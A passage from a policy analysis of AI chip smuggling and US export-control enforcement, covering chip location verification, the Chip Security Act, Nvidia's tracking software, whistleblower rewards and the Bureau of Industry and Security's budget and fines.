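The CSET researchers expect pings to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise said nobody can know how much smuggling this would deter. They warn that location verification has "significant shortcomings" that limit its value, and they think these have had too little attention.

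CSET recommends at first letting companies use any method that meets the four criteria. After a test period, BIS could either require particular methods or keep the choice open. A single body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. This would avoid a problem with CNAS's proposal, which relies on smugglers to report on themselves. An independent operator certified by BIS would run the servers, so that no chip company would be checking on its own customers.

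### Rewarding more secure chips

Chip sellers have little commercial reason to add features that might expose their customers. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, an article on the website rebuilding.tech, Tao Burga, a technology fellow at the Institute for Progress, proposed giving them an incentive. Under the proposal, BIS would apply looser export limits to chips with approved security features and tighter limits to the rest.

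Burga applied this to a license exception in a January 2025 rule, which let a company in most countries import the equivalent of up to 1,700 H100s a year without a license. Burga would have cut the limit to 200 for countries where diversion was a particular concern, including Malaysia and Singapore, but kept it at 1,700 for chips with a new "High Security" certificate.

To earn the certificate, a chip would need location verification, a feature that made it much less useful for prohibited purposes, or both. For example, a chip might slow down if someone moved it to a banned country. The chip would also have to resist tampering or show signs that it had been tampered with. BIS would approve each chip model once, and the manufacturer would have to prove that the features worked, since BIS lacks the staff to test them itself.

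The lower limit would have done little without the security features. A smuggler buying 2,400 H100s would have needed two shell companies under the old limit and twelve under Burga's. Burga notes that a shell company can cost as little as a few thousand dollars, so the extra ten would have been a trivial expense on a $120 million order. More companies would, however, have given investigators more chances to notice the smuggling.

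Burga's plan only tightens the rules, so exports would be no less restricted than before even if smugglers defeated the security features. Burga would use it only for sales to allied and neutral countries, because a determined government like China's might be able to get around the features. The same concern applies to pings, since Burga thinks state-backed groups might be the only ones able to fake replies on a large scale.

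BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the January rule, so these limits no longer matter, but the general idea could still work with the November 2026 rule. For example, BIS could approve buyers in Malaysia or Thailand faster if their chips respond to pings. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that a vice president of International Computer Concepts, an American firm that sells Nvidia hardware in Malaysia, said the firm would adopt Nvidia's tracking software if that helped its customers get approved.

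### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would require advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the bill in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a banned destination. The requirement would apply when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so chips already abroad would seem to be exempt as long as they stay with their current owners.

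The bill's definition of a security mechanism includes periodic on-site audits and inventories as well as pings, so pings are not required. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* supports the bill partly because it lets companies choose among these methods. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, instead interprets the bill as leaving that choice to the Commerce Department.

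If companies could comply with occasional site visits, the law might require little more than the inspection that failed in Malaysia. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, also objects to the word "periodic", because owners who know when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. The alleged use of dummy servers in the Supermicro case suggests the risk is real.

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the bill to the annual defense bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. China objected, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

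Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the three bills on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The same day, Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly told Scott's committee that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

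Scott was the last lawmaker who had to approve adding the bills to the defense package, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the final text, and the Chip Security Act was not law. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act seems to have a good chance of becoming law if it stays in the package. But measures can be dropped late, as in 2025, when Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove another chip bill, the Gain AI Act.

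### Industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, publicly opposed the Act in March 2026 and called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the Act, says Nvidia was more positive in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November that when technical safeguards came up, the company's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). He also said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster's account would be weak evidence by itself because he supports the bill.

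In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers can use to monitor their chips across data centers. It assesses a chip's location partly by measuring communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would make the software mandatory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the location records can be used in BIS audits.

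Nvidia says that its software already covers more than 100,000 chips, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. This doesn't show that it would work against smugglers, because those chips belong to customers who agreed to use the software, and Epoch AI estimates that several times as many chips were smuggled through 2025. The new requirement would apply to a company like Megaspeed but not to a shell company that claimed to be buying chips for its own use. Nvidia also runs the system, which is the conflict of interest that CSET wants to avoid. Huang told the Senate committee in writing that no company could stop smuggling alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

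Nvidia has also warned about security, with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". That overstates the clause it quotes, which says only that the Act does not require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing, so a company could still choose to add them.

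Pings need neither feature, because the server only receives a signed reply and has no control over the chip. Burga's certificate goes further than the Act on this point, since a chip could qualify by slowing down in a banned country. Any new software could contain flaws hackers could exploit, but Nvidia has released Fleet Intelligence as open source, so outsiders can look for flaws in it.

In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) argued that tracking was not yet viable and could do more harm than good. A common worry is that foreign customers will lose trust in American chips if the US government can monitor them. Location pings reveal little about an honest customer, but some buyers may object to any monitoring, and nobody has measured how many would switch suppliers.

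Brass and Aarne expect better tracking to help trade, because it could reduce the need for restrictions on whole countries. The November rule is one such restriction, and it makes even honest buyers in Malaysia wait for licenses. Many of these buyers might prefer tracking if BIS relaxed the rule for those who could prove where their chips were, but BIS has not yet offered to do so.

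## Proposals for whistleblower rewards and a better-equipped enforcement agency

With location checks, BIS would learn that chips had gone missing, but often only once they were in China. Employees of a server maker, distributor or data center may know about a diversion before it happens. Grunewald and Fist want the government to pay such people to report it, and a bill in Congress would create these rewards.

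### How the rewards would work

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a whistleblower program at BIS covering all export violations, including those that don't involve chips. A person whose original information led to penalties of more than $1 million would receive 10 to 30 percent of the money. Grunewald and Fist suggested the same $1 million floor, to keep trivial reports from overwhelming BIS.

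The rewards could be large because BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction. For the $120 million Malaysian order, the maximum fine would be $240 million, and the reward would then be $24 million to $72 million.

According to IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, the bill would also give BIS 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and require it to open a formal investigation if it was. Grunewald (2025) points out in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* that speed matters because few insiders will risk their careers for a reward that might take a decade to arrive.

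Whistleblowers could report anonymously, and employers could not retaliate against them. Foreigners would be eligible too, since most violations happen abroad. Singapore's arrests over $390 million worth of servers followed an anonymous tip. IAPS cites the tip as evidence that insiders will come forward, although a competitor could have sent it. Grunewald and Fist would also make it easier for foreign informants to get US visas and consider something like witness protection for those facing credible threats.

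The Treasury Department already rewards tips about money laundering and sanctions violations, and some export cases qualify. But it pays only if Treasury or the Justice Department takes action, so a tip that leads only to a BIS fine earns no reward.

The new program would need no money from Congress. BIS would put fines into an Export Compliance Accountability Fund, which would pay for the rewards and for reviewing reports. IAPS expects the fund to take a year or two to build up, since penalties have totaled $29 million in the median year since 2011. The fund might fill more slowly, however, because that figure includes criminal penalties, and IAPS notes that the fund could receive only BIS's civil fines.

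IAPS also warns that BIS would have a reason to seek unjust fines if it could spend the fund on general enforcement. IAPS recommends limiting the fund to rewards and the costs of running the program.

Businesses have objected to similar programs, arguing that employees might exaggerate or go to the government before telling their employer. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, makes whistleblowers swear that their information is true and bans people who file frivolous reports. It also rewards those who first raise the problem inside their company.

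Someone might also stage a violation to collect the reward. Grunewald thinks this would rarely pay, because the conspirators would owe the whole fine and get back at most 30 percent of it. An employee could profit by entrapping an employer, but Grunewald knows of no case of this under other successful programs.

### How well the SEC comparison holds

The bill is modeled on the SEC's whistleblower program, which Congress created in 2010. By the end of fiscal year 2024, the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. In one case, three informants shared $83 million after the brokerage firm Merrill Lynch paid $415 million for misusing customers' funds.

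Grunewald and Fist credit the program with helping to bring in $7 billion to $22 billion in penalties, a range they inferred from its $2.2 billion in awards. The penalties would be about $7 billion if every whistleblower had received 30 percent, and $22 billion if every one had received 10 percent. At the 20 percent rate that the Merrill Lynch informants received, they would be $11 billion. IAPS puts the penalties at more than $6 billion over the past decade, a shorter period.

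These figures don't show how much the SEC would have collected without the tips. According to IAPS, the program's effect on violations is understudied, but existing research suggests the program has reduced accounting fraud and deterred insider trading.

The comparison is weakest on collecting fines. A firm like Merrill Lynch has assets in the United States and needs to keep doing business there, so it pays its fines. A shell company in Malaysia may have no US assets and little money anywhere. BIS would need the Malaysian government's help to collect, and the company could close before that help came. Because whistleblowers get a share of the penalty collected, someone who exposed a large smuggling ring could receive nothing.

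The program would therefore work best against companies with a substantial US presence. IAPS points to server makers and distributors, and to foreign firms that depend on American customers or banks. One example is the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which made more than 2.9 million chip dies (the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits) for Huawei's front companies. The violation became known only when an independent research firm took apart a Huawei chip. TSMC may face a $1 billion fine, so an insider who reported the violation could have earned up to $300 million.

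Fining the seller would be harder in a case like the Malaysian one, where the smugglers apparently deceived Nvidia's inspectors. But a whistleblower at a more culpable company could supply the proof of knowledge that BIS usually wants before it imposes a fine, such as an email in which a sales manager dismissed a warning. Rewards would make it riskier for companies to avoid learning where their chips go, even if the rewards did little to punish the smugglers.

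### Private lawsuits

Grunewald and Fist also want Congress to authorize qui tam lawsuits, in which a private person sues a violator on the government's behalf and keeps part of the money recovered. The Justice Department could take over a case or leave the person to pursue it alone. If the suit succeeded, the department would set the size of the reward.

The proposed whistleblower rewards are modeled on the False Claims Act, an 1863 law against defrauding the government. In fiscal year 2022, whistleblower (qui tam) suits made up about 70 percent of cases under that law and brought in about 90 percent of the $2.2 billion recovered.

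The main advantage of private lawsuits over a whistleblower program is that a case could go ahead even if BIS lacked the staff or the will to pursue it. But a private person would find it at least as hard as BIS to collect from a foreign shell company. Smugglers are also harder to sue than companies accused of defrauding the government, because those companies tend to do business with the government.

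The legal basis is also uncertain. A federal judge in Florida ruled qui tam suits unconstitutional in 2024. The case was on appeal when Grunewald wrote about it in June 2025, and the US government had asked the appeals court to overturn the ruling.

### The bill in Congress

Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in April 2025. It sets up the whistleblower program but does not authorize qui tam suits. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version 43–1 on April 22, 2026, according to the wtfvote.us bill-tracking page *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The House version kept the 10–30 percent rewards and the $1 million threshold, according to a summary the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) published the day before the vote.

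The Senate passed an amended bill on May 20 and sent it to the House, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. As of June, the House had not yet voted on it, and the two chambers must agree on the text before it can become law.

The Act could pass more quickly as part of the annual defense bill, but it was not among the three chip bills that senators expected to add in July, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).

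### BIS's budget and staff

More tips would help only if BIS had people to investigate them. Grunewald and Fist put its enforcement budget at about $55 million in 2024, out of a total budget of $191 million. Export control officers, posted at US embassies and consulates, carry out most end-use checks. In June 2025, Grunewald wrote that a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

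More recent official figures are higher. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026), BIS's head of export enforcement, told Congress that enforcement received $87 million in fiscal year 2025. BIS's total budget was still $191 million that year, so the $55 million and $87 million figures may count different things. According to its *Annual Report to Congress*, BIS also carried out 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, up from about 1,000 in 2021. Officers posted abroad did about 88 percent of the 1,840 checks.

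Peters nevertheless described BIS's resources as "spread thin". For fiscal year 2026, the White House asked Congress to raise BIS's total budget to $313 million, a request Grunewald and Fist supported. Congress increased the budget by 23 percent, according to IAPS, which would bring it to about $235 million. BIS got a little over a third of the increase the White House requested, and plans to use some of the money to hire more agents.

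In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee also approved bills to post more export control officers abroad and modernize BIS's computer systems, according to Govly's *Markup on Various Measures* (2026).

### Better data and software

The most detailed plan for those computer systems is CSIS's 2022 paper *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, which draws on interviews with more than 50 people, including current and former BIS officials. Interviewees said analysts worked mainly with Google searches and Excel. The same search of BIS's main trade database, run twice in a row, could return different records. The Commerce Department's data covered only direct exports from the United States, so it missed the re-exports that chip smuggling depends on.

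CSIS recommended spending $25 million a year for five years on four things:

- access to commercial and public data, such as company registries, customs records and shipping records
- a system to combine these with the government's own data
- analysts with specialist skills, such as data scientists
- training for existing staff

The software would search for links that people miss. In CSIS's example, it finds that a supposed tractor manufacturer in Eastern Europe has the same phone number as a supplier to the Russian military. It could similarly link a new Malaysian cloud company to a known smuggler through a shared address or director. Analysts would check any match before BIS acted on it.

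This could shorten smugglers' head start. Former officials told CSIS that the Russian or Chinese military can sometimes set up a shell company in days, while the US government may take years to uncover one. A smuggler who used new names, addresses and phone numbers for each company would still be hard to catch.

CSIS says that modest investments could make analysts 5 to 10 times more productive, but it gives no calculation. The closest it comes is an interviewee's remark that enforcement officers spend 80 percent of their time looking for data and 20 percent analyzing it. Reversing those proportions would give them four times as much time for analysis, and even eliminating the search entirely would give them only five times as much. A tenfold gain would also require the software to make the analysis itself at least twice as fast.

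Accrete AI, one of the study's two funders, sells AI software for this kind of analysis. That is a reason to want better evidence for the productivity claim, although the complaints about BIS's systems came from many interviewees.

CSIS also recognized that better software would create more work for investigators. BIS's analysts were already finding more suspicious companies than its agents could inspect. The plan therefore includes $18.4 million a year for 48 more enforcement staff and $1.2 million for secure office space for handling classified material. With the technology, the plan would cost $44.6 million a year.

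The CNAS papers give different costs for the same plan because they count different parts of it. The 2023 paper's figure of about $45 million covers the whole package. The 2025 paper's $25 million covers only the technology and the people to run it, which would generate more leads but not fund the agents needed to follow them up.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, also argues that what BIS needs most is better technology. It mentions another source of money that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had recommended, a fee on some export license applications. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, so an average fee of $1,000 on all of them would raise about $30 million a year, enough to pay for CSIS's technology plan. Unlike fines, this income would not depend on catching violators. But the fee would fall on exporters who follow the rules and miss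 smugglers who never apply for a license.

### Help from the intelligence agencies

BIS can't get some of the information it needs from any commercial database, especially about what happens to chips inside China. Grunewald and Fist want US intelligence agencies to map the smuggling networks, estimate how many chips pass through each country, and warn BIS when a diversion is about to happen. The agencies have done similar work on drug trafficking and nuclear proliferation.

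BIS already has an Information Triage Unit, but it gathers intelligence mainly to help officials review license applications. In 2025, Grunewald and Fist considered this work largely irrelevant to chip smuggling, because few people applied for licenses to export banned chips. The work matters more now that the November 2026 rule has extended licensing to five more countries, because intelligence about a buyer could lead BIS to refuse the sale.

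Grunewald and Fist propose that the director of national intelligence make export enforcement a top priority for intelligence collection. The director and the commerce secretary would also set up a joint team of BIS enforcement staff and intelligence analysts. BIS could declassify some of the findings and share them with chip companies.

The proposal includes no cost estimate, and the agencies would have to take analysts away from other work. BIS's old computer systems are another obstacle. Officials at other agencies told CSIS that these systems made it hard to share information. Prosecutors may also be unable to use secret intelligence in court, so the intelligence would probably be more useful for blocking sales and choosing which buyers to inspect than for winning convictions.

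### Whether more enforcement would pay for itself

Grunewald and Fist argue that fines could have covered the full budget increase the White House requested, from $191 million to $313 million a year. They put the price of an H100 at about $30,000, so the maximum fine is about $60,000 per chip. At that rate, fines on 2,100 smuggled chips could bring in $126 million, more than the $122 million increase. Those 2,100 chips are less than 2 percent of the 140,000 that they estimate smugglers took to China in 2024.

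The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that BIS imposes the maximum fine every time and collects all of it. If BIS collected a tenth of the maximum on average, it would need to penalize the smuggling of about 20,000 chips a year, or one in seven of those 140,000. The extra money would also have to produce fines every year that BIS would not have collected otherwise.

Peters reported that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought in $192 million in penalties for fiscal year 2025, plus more than $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution, over three times its enforcement budget. But these sums vary widely from year to year. BIS reports about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties for calendar year 2025, up from $16 million in 2024.

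A few big cases account for much of the penalty money. A $95 million penalty against Cadence Design Systems made up almost nine-tenths of the civil fines in 2025. In February 2026, BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, the legal maximum. Both are large American companies, and neither case involved smuggled AI chips. These cases show only that BIS can collect from companies with a lot to lose in the United States.

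Penalties also rose about twentyfold before the 2026 budget increase took effect. Each year's total seems to depend more on which cases BIS finishes than on its budget, so nobody can count on future fines to cover the cost of new staff. Under current rules, fines go to the Treasury rather than to BIS, so Congress would still have to approve a bigger budget each year. The stronger argument for a bigger budget is that it could keep chips out of China, which would be worth the cost even if fines never covered it.

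### Higher fines and less guidance

BIS wants the power to impose larger fines. The current maximum is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Peters told Congress that this was too low to deter violations, and pointed out that the equivalent law on arms exports allows about $1.2 million per violation. Raising the $374,000 figure would matter mainly in small cases, because twice the value of a large chip order is already far more than $1.2 million.

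Congress is also considering giving BIS more time to build cases. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records a 44–0 vote for a ten-year limit on bringing export control cases. The extra time could help with smuggling through several layers of companies, which takes years to investigate.

Fines have already risen to three times their recent average, according to CSIS findings reported by Newsroom America in October 2026. But CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* noted in September that the government has cut back on training and outreach for exporters. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) also found less public engagement and slower licensing, amid high staff turnover and a long government shutdown.

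BIS's own figures are more favorable. It answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal year 2025, about 15 percent more than the year before. It took an average of 62 days to process a license application in 2025, compared with 60 in 2024. But answering inquiries can't replace training, because it helps only companies that already know they have a question.

*Mind the Gap*, a CSIS analysis (Powers, 2026), calls for steps to keep compliance manageable as BIS concentrates on enforcement. This matters for chip smuggling because the November rule requires sellers to investigate who owns each customer. Nvidia can hire lawyers to interpret this requirement, but a small distributor may not know which warning signs to look for, and larger fines will not fix that. If the rules are unclear, the distributor may also turn away honest customers to be safe. Training would not stop distributors that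 knowingly help smugglers, so BIS would still need informants, investigators and penalties it can collect for those cases.
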